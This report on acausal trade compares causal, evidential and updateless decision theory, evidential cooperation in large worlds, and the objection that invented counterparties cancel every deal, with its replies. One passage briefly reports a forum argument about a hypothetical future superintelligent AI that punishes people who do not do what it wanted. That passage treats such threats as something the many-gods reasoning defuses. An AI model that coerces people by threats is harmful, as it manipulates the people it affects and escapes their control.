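# Can Acausal Trade with Unknown Entities Guide Action? The Objection from Invented Counterparties

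## Trade between agents who never interact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect each other or check what the other did. Each still acts in the other's interest, either because it can predict the other's choice or because the two reason so much alike that one's choice is a guide to the other's. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. People have applied it to partners ranging from an exact duplicate in the next room to civilisations too distant for any signal to reach. It is much less clear whether it also applies to partners about whom one knows nothing. An old objection holds that for every imagined partner who would reward an act, one can imagine another who would reward the opposite.

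### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The simplest case has two players and a single round. Each player sits alone in front of a transparent box holding $1,000 and may take the money or leave it. Leaving it earns the player nothing, but the other player then receives $1 million. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, put the game in this form. It is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Taking the money makes a player $1,000 richer whatever the other does, but if both take it, they get $1,000 each instead of the $1 million each they would have received by both leaving it. Because there is only one round, neither can punish or reward the other later.

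If the other player is an exact copy facing an identical box in an identical room, and both decide deterministically, the copy does whatever the original does. This rules out the two outcomes in which they choose differently, leaving a choice between $1,000 and $1 million.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagined a traveller who walks up to what looks like a giant mirror but feels flesh instead of glass. The universe is symmetrical, and the figure opposite is the traveller's double. The traveller cannot cause the double to throw a stone, but by throwing one ensures that the double does too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it just as good as causing for getting something done. Lewis concluded the opposite, that one should take the extra thousand however alike the players are, because whether the million arrives does not depend on what one does now.

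The dispute arises even when the players are not perfect copies. If p is the probability that they choose alike, leaving the thousand is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking it is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Leaving it is therefore worth more on average when p exceeds 0.5005. Lewis pointed out that two strangers are similar enough for the two ways of reasoning to recommend different choices if they choose alike just slightly more often than two coin tosses would match, though he still favored taking the thousand. The threshold is this low because the million is a thousand times the thousand, and it rises as that ratio shrinks.

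### The donation game

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried a larger version on real people, which he describes in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He sent twenty friends a letter asking each to reply C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", with cash prizes and no consultation allowed. Hofstadter hoped all twenty would choose C. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the answer, everyone will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. On this argument, the only outcomes worth comparing are "all C" and "all D", and everyone prefers "all C". Fourteen of the twenty defected. One of them, Sidney Nagel, explained that his choice would not change anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' replies as fixed.

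Superrationality is cooperating because agents who reason alike tend to make the same choice. Hofstadter called thinkers "superrational" if they follow this argument and rely on one another to follow it.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) restates the game with simpler payoffs. There are again 20 players, each of whom cares only about their own bank balance. Playing C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while playing D gives oneself $5. Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone plays C, but only $5 if everyone plays D. A lone defector among cooperators gets $43, and a lone cooperator among defectors gets nothing. When k of the others cooperate, C pays 2k dollars and D pays 2k + 5.

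Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. One player's reply has no effect on k, so a follower of CDT uses the same estimate of k for both acts, finds D exactly $5 better, and defects, even against 19 perfect copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to bring it about.

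Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a player should choose the act that would lead them to expect the best outcome if they learned they had chosen it. The player's estimate of k, the number of other cooperators, may differ between the two acts because their own choice is evidence about how similar people choose. C is worth 2 × E[k | C], where E[k | C] is the number of other cooperators the player would expect on learning that they had played C, and D is worth 2 × E[k | D] + 5. So a follower of EDT cooperates if the expected number of other cooperators is more than 2.5 higher given C than given D. With 19 other players, each must on average be over 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the player cooperates than if the player defects. This condition is easily met if the others are copies of the player, but it is unclear whether Hofstadter's actual friends met it.

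Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that one should follow the policy that looked best before one's particular observations came in. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, began by asking an agent to think of itself as a program choosing its own output. The choice settles what that program returns wherever it runs, and also what any logically equivalent program returns on the same input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact form of a later version. For every possible rule f that assigns an output to each input, the agent computes

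EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is how good E is. It picks the rule with the highest total and only then looks up what that rule prescribes for the input it has received.

Against copies, EDT and UDT both recommend C, but they can differ once a player learns what the others are likely to do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting replies in the donation game. The worker tells a player who is about to post a C that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is now almost no further evidence about what the others will do. Given the prediction, C pays $2 and D pays $7, so a follower of EDT switches to D. If the postal worker tells every player something similar, they all switch. A follower of UDT instead chooses the policy that would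 have been best before the conversation. If the others reason the same way, that policy is to cooperate whatever the postal worker says. A group that follows it makes the prediction false, and each member collects $38.

A second case, "counterfactual mugging", has no other players. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being the sort of person who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing after tails, although their followers would have seen the value of agreeing before the toss. UDT recommends paying for the sake of the heads outcome, even though it did not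 occur.

Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. Their answers to Newcomb's problem, which Lewis showed to be the same puzzle with a predictor in the other prisoner's place, give a rough measure of the split. Oesterheld reports a survey by Bourget and Chalmers in which about 30% of professional philosophers would take the extra thousand and about 20% would leave it. CDT does allow some cooperation. Someone who learns today that they will be copied tonight can commit now to cooperating, and thereby cause all the future copies to cooperate tomorrow. But this works only for copies made after the commitment, so it gives no reason to cooperate with an agent who already exists somewhere else.

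### Traders with different goals

The players so far have been near-duplicates in mirror-image positions, but acausal trade doesn't require this. *Acausal Trade*, a wiki article on LessWrong, the online forum where Dai's theory first appeared, gives a toy example with two agents who want different things. T values time most, while S values space most. Each may be in a universe with plenty of time or in one with plenty of space, and neither can reach the other. A T-agent in a space-rich universe can do little for itself, but it could do a great deal for S by running S's program instead of its own. An S-agent in a time-rich universe could do the same for T.

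Suppose a universe is worth 10 to the agent whose favourite resource abounds there and 1 to the other agent, and each kind of universe is equally likely. A T-agent that keeps whatever it finds expects 5.5. If both agents hand over the universes that suit the other better, the T-agent expects 10, with 5 from its own universe and 5 from the S-agent's. But the T-agent does not know whether an S-agent exists, so let q be the probability that one exists and will hand over its time-rich universe if and only if the T-agent follows the same policy. Trading is then worth 5 + 5q to the T-agent, which is more than 5.5 when q is above 0.1. An S-agent that would hand over its universe regardless does not affect the decision, because the T-agent receives that universe either way.

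The LessWrong article moves rather quickly from "both do better if both trade" to "the trade will occur". T would do better still if S traded and T did not, which is the lone defector's $43 over again. The article's answer is that a partner clever enough to predict T will predict the cheating as well. That answer is only as good as the prediction, and the article lists several ways to come by one:

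- The agents might know each other's source code.
- They might know that they have similar minds, so that each can use its own reasoning as a model of the other's.
- One might simulate the other or work out its behaviour analytically.
- Or it might be enough to know that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the agent wants them).

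The most developed proposal of this kind, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), relies on similarity. It proposes superrational cooperation between correlated agents in distant, unreachable parts of a large universe. Oesterheld, who called it "multiverse-wide superrationality", gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. This person can gain 1 more unit by their own standards, or produce 100 units for distant agents who also value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an art-lover lives where art is abundant and a lot of misery could easily be prevented. If the two think about such choices in the same way, each one's generosity is evidence of the other's. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) reserves the phrase "acausal trade" for agents who reach agreement by simulating each other,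 and treats ECL as a close parallel. In the wider and more common sense, ECL is one form of acausal trade.

### What a deal needs

Whichever way the agents come to rely on each other, a deal has four requirements.

1. The other agent exists. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, models the situation as a set of separate rooms, each holding an agent with some probability. In Treutlein's model, an agent that gives zero probability to a type of partner can expect nothing from it.
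2. The other agent cares about something one can affect. A distant agent with no interest in what happens here gains nothing from favours done here.
3. The other agent can affect something one cares about. The LessWrong article adds that the parties must be close enough in power for the weaker to have something worth offering.
4. The other agent's behaviour depends on one's own choice or policy. A reader of the LessWrong post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) put the difficulty bluntly. If a stranger will donate to my charity because he thinks I am likely to leave him an apple, I get the donation even if I leave no apple, so why bother?

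Two of these are less strict than they seem. On the third, Oesterheld argues that ECL requires help to come back from somewhere, but not necessarily from the agents one helps. Helping agents who could never help in return can make sense because it is evidence that others, whom one cannot help, are being generous too. The first depends largely on how much of its knowledge an updateless agent disregards when deciding. Someone who pays in counterfactual mugging does so to benefit in a possibility they already know is unreal, and one could imagine trading on the same basis with agents who might have existed but don't. Armstrong leaves such trade out and warns that allowing it could radically change acausal trade, perhaps turning it into the service of every possible goal at once.

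The expected value of such a trade is the product of how likely the partner is to exist, how much it can give, and how strongly its actions correlate with one's own choice. If any of these is zero, the trade is worth nothing. For example, a powerful partner that certainly exists is worth nothing to someone whose choice makes no difference to what it does.

### How much one knows about the other party

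The requirements may hold even when an agent has no grounds for believing that they do. But the grounds can be excellent. Leslie's traveller can see the double, knows what it wants from the traveller's own wishes, and can test the connection by waving an arm. With a known copy, almost the only thing left to doubt is how accurate the copy is.

Often one knows only what kind of agent the other is. Lewis's fellow prisoner may be a complete stranger, but is still a human being in the same predicament. The partners in ECL are more remote, since nobody has observed one. Oesterheld can still describe them as products of biological and cultural evolution who have thought about decision theory, and use this to guess at their values. Any of this could be wrong, and it is also disputable whether so slight a resemblance makes one's own choice evidence about theirs. But evidence bears on these guesses,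 so the estimate of q should improve as physics or biology advances.

Finally, there are entities we know nothing about, possible partners that someone has described without offering evidence that they exist. This report usually calls such an entity a "posited counterparty", where a counterparty is the other agent in a possible deal. The LessWrong article appears to allow such partners. Its traders need not know what the others are like, or even whether any exist, and can rely on guessed probabilities. The article also concedes that when goals are complex, an agent may be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing and trading. It proposes that the agent spread favours over many possible partners in proportion to their probability, but this requires the agent to have those probabilities already.

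Another reader of *Who's afraid of acausal trades* thought that talk of two agents modelling each other misleads people on this point. That reader argued that, in the cases that matter, an agent knows nothing about its partner beyond what it can deduce from a general picture of the universe. Such a picture may supply one requirement without the others. For instance, the LessWrong article suggests that a superintelligence could infer that other superintelligences probably exist, since intelligence is useful for almost any goal. But for the same reason, knowing that they exist would give it almost no information about what they want.

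### Two questions about trade with the unknown

People who argue about acausal trade with unknown entities are often arguing about different things. Some doubt that it can ever be rational to do something for the sake of what a causally disconnected agent does. The copy and the donation game are the right cases for debating this, because nothing else about them is in doubt. Someone who agrees with Lewis about these cases needs no further objection about strangers, while someone who agrees with Leslie or Hofstadter has so far accepted the principle only for partners whose wishes and ways of thinking are known.

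The other question is whether the trade is action-guiding, meaning that it favours one available act over another. A principle can be coherent without doing this. Oesterheld says that superrationality on its own does not seem "particularly action-guiding", because on Earth we usually have much better evidence about other people than our own choices provide. With posited counterparties, the problem is instead that we have no evidence at all. Suppose a T-agent accepts all the arguments above for trade and finds itself in a space-rich universe. It knows that q must exceed 0.1, but it has no observation from which to estimate q. It can also conceive of an agent that would reward it for keeping the universe to itself, just as easily as it conceived of S. Can the mere possibility of S give it a reason to hand the universe over?

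## The argument that invented counterparties cancel every deal

Critics of acausal trade argue that it cannot guide action, because no counterparty we imagine is the only possible one. One critic, writing on LessWrong in September 2025, imagined someone who wants to fill the multiverse (the whole collection of universes, if there is more than one) with triangles. This person does something here that an agent in another universe would like, and in return that agent makes triangles there. But for every universe B where someone would reward us for an act, the critic argued, there is another universe C where someone would reward us for not doing it. The triangle-lover has to decide whether B or C deserves more weight. The critic doubted that anything could settle this, even Solomonoff induction, a formal rule that gives simpler hypotheses more weight.

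This kind of objection is familiar from debates about Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to aim at believing in God even without enough evidence. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan describes the usual complaint that Pascal considered only the Christian God.

### The argument step by step

Let X be any act that someone might do for the sake of posited counterparties, and let not-X be leaving it undone. The argument runs as follows.

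1. For any possible agent who would repay X, there is a possible agent who would repay not-X just as well.
2. One knows nothing that favours the existence of either agent over the other.
3. So the repayments one can expect for X and for not-X cancel.
4. X has a cost.
5. So X is not worth doing for the sake of such agents.

Suppose doing X uses up 1 unit of whatever one cares about, and someone describes an agent, B, who wants X done. One's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that B exists is 0.001. If B exists, doing X raises the chance that B delivers by 0.5, and delivery is worth 10,000 units. B therefore adds 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 5 units to the expected value of X, which is more than the 1 unit that X uses up.

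An opposed counterparty, C, is a possible agent who rewards the opposite of what B rewards. One's credence in C is also 0.001, the prize is also 10,000, and doing X lowers the chance that C delivers by 0.5. Including C therefore lowers the value of X by 5, to 5 − 5 − 1 = −1.

Suppose B delivers with probability 0.6 if one does X and 0.1 if one doesn't, and C's probabilities are reversed. Someone who does X can expect 6 from B and 1 from C, while someone who doesn't can expect 1 from B and 6 from C. Both expect 7 in total, but the person who does X gives up 1 to do it. Expected values add in this way whether or not B and C could both exist.

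A bigger prize doesn't help. If delivery were worth ten billion, B would add five million, C would subtract five million, and X would still be worth −1. Discounting B's offer for uncertainty doesn't help either, because the same discount applies to C's. Defenders of acausal trade often point out that all trade involves uncertainty, and that a buyer who doubts delivery offers less. That is a fair answer to someone whose only doubt is whether B exists.

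The argument doesn't favour inaction either. If X had a payoff of 1 instead of −1, B and C would still cancel, and one should do X. In both cases, one should choose as if nobody had mentioned B or C.

### Where the opposed agents come from

A contributor to an older debate about counterfactual mugging worked out a systematic way to construct agents like C, although C looks like a trick the critic introduces exactly when it is needed. In that debate, Omega is the predictor who asks for $100 when a coin lands tails.

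An agent might predict whether a person would pay Omega, then do one thing if the prediction is yes and another if it is no. The agent's "dual" does the same two things the other way round. Every such agent has exactly one dual and is the dual of its own dual, so the whole population falls into pairs. If each agent is as likely as its dual, the two cancel out, and the population as a whole gives a person no reason to be a payer rather than a refuser. This argument doesn't require knowing what the agents want or how many there are.

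The contributor made an exception for Omega itself. In the thought experiment, Omega explains its rules and we are supposed to know that it is honest. Omega's dual would give the same explanation but reward people who refuse, so it would be lying. Someone who trusts the explanation therefore has a reason to think Omega is more likely than its dual. The contributor was also uneasy that the argument needs every pair to balance, and couldn't prove that tiny probabilities wouldn't dominate the result if some pairs were slightly unbalanced, especially when the stakes are high. If there are infinitely many pairs and the prizes grow fast enough, the total also depends on the order in which one adds them up, and putting each agent next to its dual is only one possible order.

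A less carefully invented counterparty can outweigh a deal instead of just cancelling it. Another participant gave equal credence to Omega and to "Nomega", a being who pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega and nothing to anyone who would pay. Someone committed to paying then expects 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475, while someone committed to refusing expects 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. Refusing does better because Omega pays only on heads, whereas Nomega pays whenever it exists. With these prizes, paying is the better policy only if one's credence in Nomega is below about a third. So an opposed counterparty exactly cancels a deal only if its credence, its prize and its sensitivity to one's choice all match. A dual matches the prize and the sensitivity by definition, but the definition doesn't determine how much credence to give it.

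A third participant objected that inventing beings like Nomega could justify any answer to any thought experiment. One could just as easily invent a being who pays $50,000 to people who *would* pay Omega, or beings who reward defection or cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This participant thought it better to leave such beings out, and added that the incentives of unspecified beings vary so much that they almost certainly cancel out anyway.

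A critic of trade with the unknown can agree. Omega is stipulated in counterfactual mugging, so it still has to be considered after the unspecified beings cancel out. Posited counterparties are not stipulated, so once they cancel out, the only remaining consideration is what the agent gives up by doing X.

### Equal weights or no weights

Step 3 doesn't follow directly from premise 2. Someone can know nothing that favours B over C without believing in them equally. To get from one to the other, the critic needs a rule that people should spread their credence evenly when nothing favours any of the options.

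Some critics don't want this rule. The critic who used the triangle example suspected that there is no objectively correct way to assign weights to imaginable universes. In the debate about Omega, one participant compared deciding whether to be a payer with guessing the colour of a bead from a jar one has never looked into.

If B and C have equal weights, X is worth exactly −1 and one shouldn't do it. If they have no weights, X has no numerical value. The critic can still say that B gives no reason to do X, but it is less clear that one should refuse, because the unknown repayments haven't cancelled out. Refusing would require a further rule, such as "decide by the losses you know about and ignore what you can't weigh". Many people would find that rule sensible, but it is an addition to the argument and someone could reject it.

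### What cancellation would prove

Suppose that the argument works, with equal weights. Contradictory offers would then make trade with the unknown idle. They wouldn't make it self-contradictory.

One neighbour might offer you $5 to wear a hat tomorrow, and another might offer you $5 not to. Each offer makes sense and would be worth taking on its own, but together they don't help you decide whether to wear the hat. Similarly, someone can accept everything Hofstadter and Leslie said about cooperating with one's double and also accept that B and C together don't change the case for choosing X. Acausal trade would still be a coherent idea, but it wouldn't guide action in this case.

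A small piece of information can also change the result. If you learn that the second neighbour often forgets to pay, you have a reason to wear the hat.

People who raise the point about B and C usually go on to make a different objection, and the shift is easy to miss. In an exchange in March 2026, for example, a defender of acausal trade described a student of history who finds evidence of a civilisation that cared a great deal about apples in particular places and would pay for them with gifts to charity. Nothing suggests that this civilisation died out. The student leaves an apple in the right spot, hoping that the civilisation's descendants will send $50 to the student's favourite charity.

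A commenter replied that real acausal traders would know only that any of infinitely many civilisations might exist, and that perhaps a fraction of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less would have views about apples. None of these civilisations would know that the student exists. Probably half of them would want apples kept *away* from such spots, and would respond to an apple by giving to the "Puppy-Kicking Foundation". Finding out which group is larger would take more thought than the question is worth.

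The apple-haters cancel the apple-lovers, as C cancels B. But the objection based on the figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is about size, and it would hold even if every one of those civilisations loved apples. Besides cancellation, critics raise three other objections, which one might call dilution, selection and fabrication. Each would prove something different, and a defender needs a different answer to each.

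### Dilution: too many possible agents

A commenter on the triangle example expressed dilution as a count, writing that there are more possible agents than "atom-femtoseconds" in the universe. A femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second, and multiplying the usual estimates for the number of atoms in the observable universe and its age in femtoseconds gives a little over 10¹¹². So using even one atom for one femtosecond to model a particular partner gives that partner far more than its share of attention. The best one can do is consider some sort of average over an enormously broad class of agents, who in turn would be thinking about an enormously broad class that includes oneself.

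The commenter then posed a dilemma about what these agents want. It depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

- If the thesis is true even in a very weak form, the agents' wishes go in so many directions that what they would do for one's own kind comes to practically nothing. The commenter thought it wouldn't be enough to affect one atom.
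- If the thesis is completely false, other intelligent agents already want what one wants oneself. They will pursue it anyway, and there is nothing to trade.

Trade is worthwhile only between these extremes. The commenter guessed that this would require between 10 and 10³⁰ plausible sets of preferences for intelligent agents, whereas one would naturally expect a number with billions upon billions of digits. Even if the number were in that range, the other agents would have to exist and believe that agents like oneself exist.

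Becoming cleverer may not help much. Another sceptic argued that as agents become more complex, the number of goals they might have grows much faster than their ability to reason about one another. For example, there are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten outcomes from best to worst and about 2.4 billion billion ways to rank twenty, even without counting differences in how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another.

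Dilution makes the deal in the running example not worth taking. If the credence of 0.001 is divided among a million possible agents who each want something different, each agent gets a credence of one in a billion, and its offer is worth 0.000005 instead of 5. Nobody should give up 1 for that. The agents don't need to oppose each other for this to happen. One might want apples in particular places, while another might be a crystal person (an example from a different discussion) who wants nobody to break rocks.

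So dilution, if sound, makes the trade small. But dilution depends on how many different things the agents want, which is much harder to count than the agents themselves. If all million of them wanted X, their tiny contributions would add up to 5 again.

A large enough prize also overcomes dilution. Suppose the credence is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and X again loses 1 unit of value and raises the chance of delivery by 0.5. The prize would then have to be worth more than 2 × 10¹⁰⁰. That is absurdly large, but someone inventing counterparties can promise any prize. Cancellation blocks this, because C's prize grows along with B's. However, slight evidence that B is likelier than C upsets cancellation, while it doesn't weaken dilution. Critics therefore have good reason to use both arguments, as long as they notice that they are using two.

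In reply to the counting argument, a defender said that trading in a multiverse means finding one suitable partner, not dealing with everybody, and suggested several ways to narrow the search. The commenter answered that the search was still hopelessly large, and that finding one partner wouldn't be enough anyway, because one would have to average over all the agents to get any value.

The commenter didn't give enough support for that last step. If I have found B and the other agents have no interest in X, I can deal with B and ignore the rest. I need to average over them only if some would withhold, because of X, something I would otherwise have received. So the argument depends on cancellation again, and the number of agents alone doesn't support it.

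A better objection is that the search may use up more than the deal would bring. In the running example, a deal with B alone would bring a profit of 4. If finding out whether B is more likely than C would use up more than 4, the search isn't worth starting. Another commenter made a similar complaint about partners in other universes, who would each have to work out that the other exists and is modelling them in return. The commenter thought this was not impossible in theory, but almost certainly not worth the effort.

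### Selection: whoever names the partner picks the conclusion

Another commenter in the apple exchange suspected that for any partner someone wants to convince you about, there are any number of rivals they would prefer you not to think about, all of whom want different things from you. Pascal, for example, considered only atheism and the traditional god of his own culture.

With the earlier numbers, someone who has heard only of B will think X is worth 5 − 1 = 4, someone who has heard only of C will think it is worth −5 − 1 = −6, and someone who has heard of both will think it is worth −1. An advocate can therefore make X's value seem positive or negative by choosing which agents to mention, without lying about any of them.

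The forum post *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* uses this kind of reasoning against threats. Suppose someone warns that a future superintelligent AI will punish people who don't do what it would have wanted. According to the post, a different AI might punish them for doing it. Anyone who gives in to the warning lets the person who issued it decide which AI to worry about.

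Selection doesn't require a dishonest advocate. People who invent partners by themselves also have to choose which to consider first, and will probably start with partners who resemble them or who appear in stories they know.

If this objection is sound, a description of B is very poor evidence for B, because the speaker would have offered it whether or not B existed. But B may still exist, and the objection doesn't establish how many agents would reward X. Someone who drew up a much fuller list of possible agents might find that the total is −1, as the critics expect, or that it is well above zero. Only the cancellation argument, which assumes equal weights, would let us predict the total without that list.

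### Fabrication: a figment cannot pay

The most direct objection is that an invented partner doesn't exist and so can't do anything for anybody. It came up in a discussion of *Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015), which suggests that people already behave as if they traded with partners in situations that never happened. For example, you help a friend in trouble because the friend would help you if your positions were reversed. On this view, the golden rule is roughly what would result from a trade with the person who has your place in the reversed situation.

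A reader called Lumifer rejected this idea, arguing that a counterfactual situation is made up, so nobody can trade with someone in it, who is only a figment of their own imagination. The friend in trouble is real, Lumifer said, but helping a friend without expecting repayment is altruism rather than trade.

owencb gave two answers. One was that the partner may be a real person elsewhere in a large multiverse, and that being able to picture such a person is some evidence that there is one. The other was that pretending to trade with a figment can be a convenient way of trading with real people who follow the same rule, because it is easier to work out than anything more exact. Lumifer replied that people in other branches of a multiverse aren't counterfactual if one assumes that they exist. Another reader agreed that this would be a straightforward case of acausal trade.

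Lumifer is right that an imaginary agent can't carry out its side of a trade, but a real agent may still fit a description that someone made up. If I invent a beekeeper in Porto called Ana, there may happen to be one. If she exists, she might send me honey, though not because I thought of her. Likewise, a credence of 0.001 in B is a credence that some agent fits B's description, and it can be reasonable even if the description was invented. It is still fair to ask where the 0.001 came from. It can't have come from the ease of picturing B, as owencb's first answer suggests, because C is just as easy to picture, so B and C would get equal support and cancel again.

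LessWrong's wiki article on acausal trade addresses the related worry of whether anyone can care about beings who may not exist. It observes that people do this all the time. They may be upset to read that someone has destroyed an ancient artefact in a distant country, even if another report says the artefact never existed. This is true, and it means that someone could want to do B a favour, but it doesn't follow that B can return it.

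A more radical version of the objection came from a commenter who doubted that "this other universe is real" is the kind of claim that has a probability, since it isn't obvious what "real" means for something that could never affect us. The commenter remarked that a number and a keyboard both exist, but we don't mean the same thing by "exist" in the two cases. On this view, it was a mistake to assign B any credence at all.

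If the fabrication objection is sound, there is no trade at all. Neither B nor C adds anything to the value of X, so X is worth −1, the loss from doing it. The cancellation objection gives the same answer for an incompatible reason, because it requires C to count for as much as B. A critic who is certain that all of these agents are figments doesn't need C. If astronomers somehow found good evidence for a civilisation that rewards X, the fabrication objection would no longer apply, but a critic who relies on cancellation would ask whether there was also evidence for a civilisation that punishes X.

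### What the argument takes for granted

The cancellation objection is the broadest of the four, since it is meant to apply to any act and any prize, but it also relies on the most assumptions.

The argument assumes that for every possible agent who rewards X, there is another who rewards not-X. It is hard to deny that people can describe such pairs. But for the deal to work, a counterparty has to be able to predict the chooser's decision or resemble the chooser closely enough, and agents who meet this condition may not be able to reward opposite things as freely as invented agents do.

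The argument assumes that the two agents are equally likely, which defenders often reject. One reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* is that people use some broad prior (the credences they start from before looking at any evidence), and that they would pay a mugger because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. A reader of *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* objected that nobody will pick an AI at random from the space of possible minds, since people build AI systems to do something useful and most possible minds could not do that. The original poster asked in reply whether an AI's future behaviour wasn't more or less impossible to predict. The critic with the triangles would object to both of them that the probabilities they are arguing about may not exist.

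The argument also assumes that one's choice changes the chance of delivery by the same amount for B and C. The running example uses 0.5 for both, but nothing supports either figure. If a stranger's behaviour has no connection with what one does, the right figure is 0, and neither B nor C matters. If one's choice is better evidence about agents who think like oneself, and those agents mostly want X, then B and C no longer cancel out.

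The cancellation argument also assumes that strangers' wishes are spread evenly enough that no act comes out ahead. The dilution argument needs a similar assumption, because a million tiny reasons to do X would add up if most possible agents wanted X. As a possible example, *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* mentions that a future AI might benefit from donations to AI research whatever its final goal is. If almost any agent would want certain things, an agent that rewards the opposite may be much less plausible, even though it is still easy to invent.

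## The reply that counterparties count by probability and responsiveness

Defenders of acausal trade can accept that for every agent who would reward X, there is a possible agent who would reward not doing X. They deny that the second agent must count for as much as the first. Describing an agent doesn't give it any weight. How much B or C should affect a decision depends on how likely it is to exist, how far its behaviour depends on the decision, and how much it can deliver.

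### Adding up the counterparties

Let c be one's credence that a counterparty exists and v the value of what it can deliver. Its responsiveness, r, is the probability that it delivers if one does X, minus the probability that it delivers if one doesn't, supposing in both cases that it exists. An agent who rewards X has a positive r, and an agent who rewards not-X has a negative one. The case for X is then

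value of X = Σ (c × r × v) − cost of X,

where the sum runs over all possible counterparties.

In the running example, B contributes 5 and doing X uses up 1. Suppose one has some reason to think C is only a fifth as likely as B, with a credence of 0.0002 instead of 0.001. C then contributes 0.0002 × (−0.5) × 10,000 = −1, and X is worth 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. One should therefore do X, even though C is possible and wants exactly the opposite of what B wants.

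X breaks even when the credence in C is 0.0008, because C then takes away 4 of B's 5 units and the remaining unit just covers X's cost. So the critic needs C to be only four-fifths as likely as B, not equally likely, to make X pointless here.

That margin shrinks as the prizes grow. If B and C could each deliver 100,000 units instead of 10,000, C would have to be 98% as likely as B to stop the deal. The size of the prizes made no difference when the credences were equal, but larger prizes magnify the effect of any difference between them. This is a problem for the defender too. With prizes of ten billion, X is worth doing if B's credence exceeds C's by more than 0.0000000002, and nobody can estimate the chances of unseen agents that precisely. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* concedes that astronomically large payoffs leave this reasoning open to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets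 their way by promising a reward too large for any doubt to outweigh. The post doesn't try to solve the problem.

A critic can't restore the balance by describing more opponents. Suppose the credence of 0.0002 covers every agent who would reward not-X in the way C does. If someone describes ten such agents, each with a different history, they have to share the 0.0002, and together they still subtract 1. Treutlein wants the same property in a model of bargaining between distant agents, and adopts weights under which splitting one kind of agent into two identical kinds doesn't change the outcome.

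This also answers part of the worry about selection. An advocate who mentions only B hasn't made C any less likely, so a listener who has never thought about C gets the sum wrong. People do make that mistake, and knowing the formula doesn't help them think of the agents they have overlooked.

Multiplying c by r assumes that doing X is no evidence about whether the counterparty exists. If X is evidence of that, one has to compare the probability that the agent exists and delivers given X with the same probability given not-X. Under causal decision theory, r is zero for every agent that one's actions can't affect, so the reply helps only people who already accept trade with a double.

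### Certain to exist and worth nothing

Suppose an agent, D, certainly exists and will deliver 10,000 units with probability 0.6 whatever one does. D's responsiveness is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so D adds nothing to the case for X, even though D is a thousand times as likely to exist as B and more generous on average.

The story of the student and the apple illustrates the difference between probability and responsiveness. The student has records of a civilisation that loved apples and none of one that hated them, which is the kind of reason for unequal credences that the critic said was missing. But a reader of *Who's afraid of acausal trades* noticed that the story assumes responsiveness without justifying it. We naturally imagine that the civilisation's descendant checks whether the apple is there, and then the apple causes the donation in the ordinary way. If nobody can check, the descendant's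 behaviour has to depend on the student's choice in some other way, and records that the civilisation loved apples are no evidence that it does.

The post answers in principle that if you will act when I act and won't when I don't, we have enough of a connection to trade on, whether or not anyone calls it causal. Anyone who accepts the case of the double should accept this too. But it describes an r of 1, and doesn't establish that any particular stranger has an r above zero.

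Differences in responsiveness can also unbalance two equally likely counterparties. Suppose C is as likely as B, at 0.001, but one's choice moves C's behaviour by only 0.1 instead of 0.5. C then contributes −1, and X is worth 3 again. C may be less responsive because it predicts poorly, or because it reasons so differently from oneself that one's own choice is weak evidence about what C will do. So a critic who proved that B and C are equally likely would still have to compare how responsive they are. If B is the poor predictor instead, X is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, and the critic's conclusion holds by a wide margin.

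### Trading places with a neighbour

In a post on counterfactual trade, owencb tries to find partners for whom c and r are not hopelessly small. Owencb argues that most acausal trade is prevented by the difficulty of working out which unreachable agents exist and what they would do, which is very hard. Imagining reversals of an actual situation might offer a shortcut.

Suppose Ben's house has flooded and his neighbour Ann is deciding whether to help. She can easily picture the reverse, in which her house flooded and Ben's didn't. The trade is between Ann and the Ben in that reversed situation. Ann helps her own neighbour Ben, and the other Ben helps the other Ann. For this to work, Ann and the other Ben must each readily think of the other's situation. Ann must also care what happens to the other Ann, and the other Ben must care what happens to Ann's neighbour.

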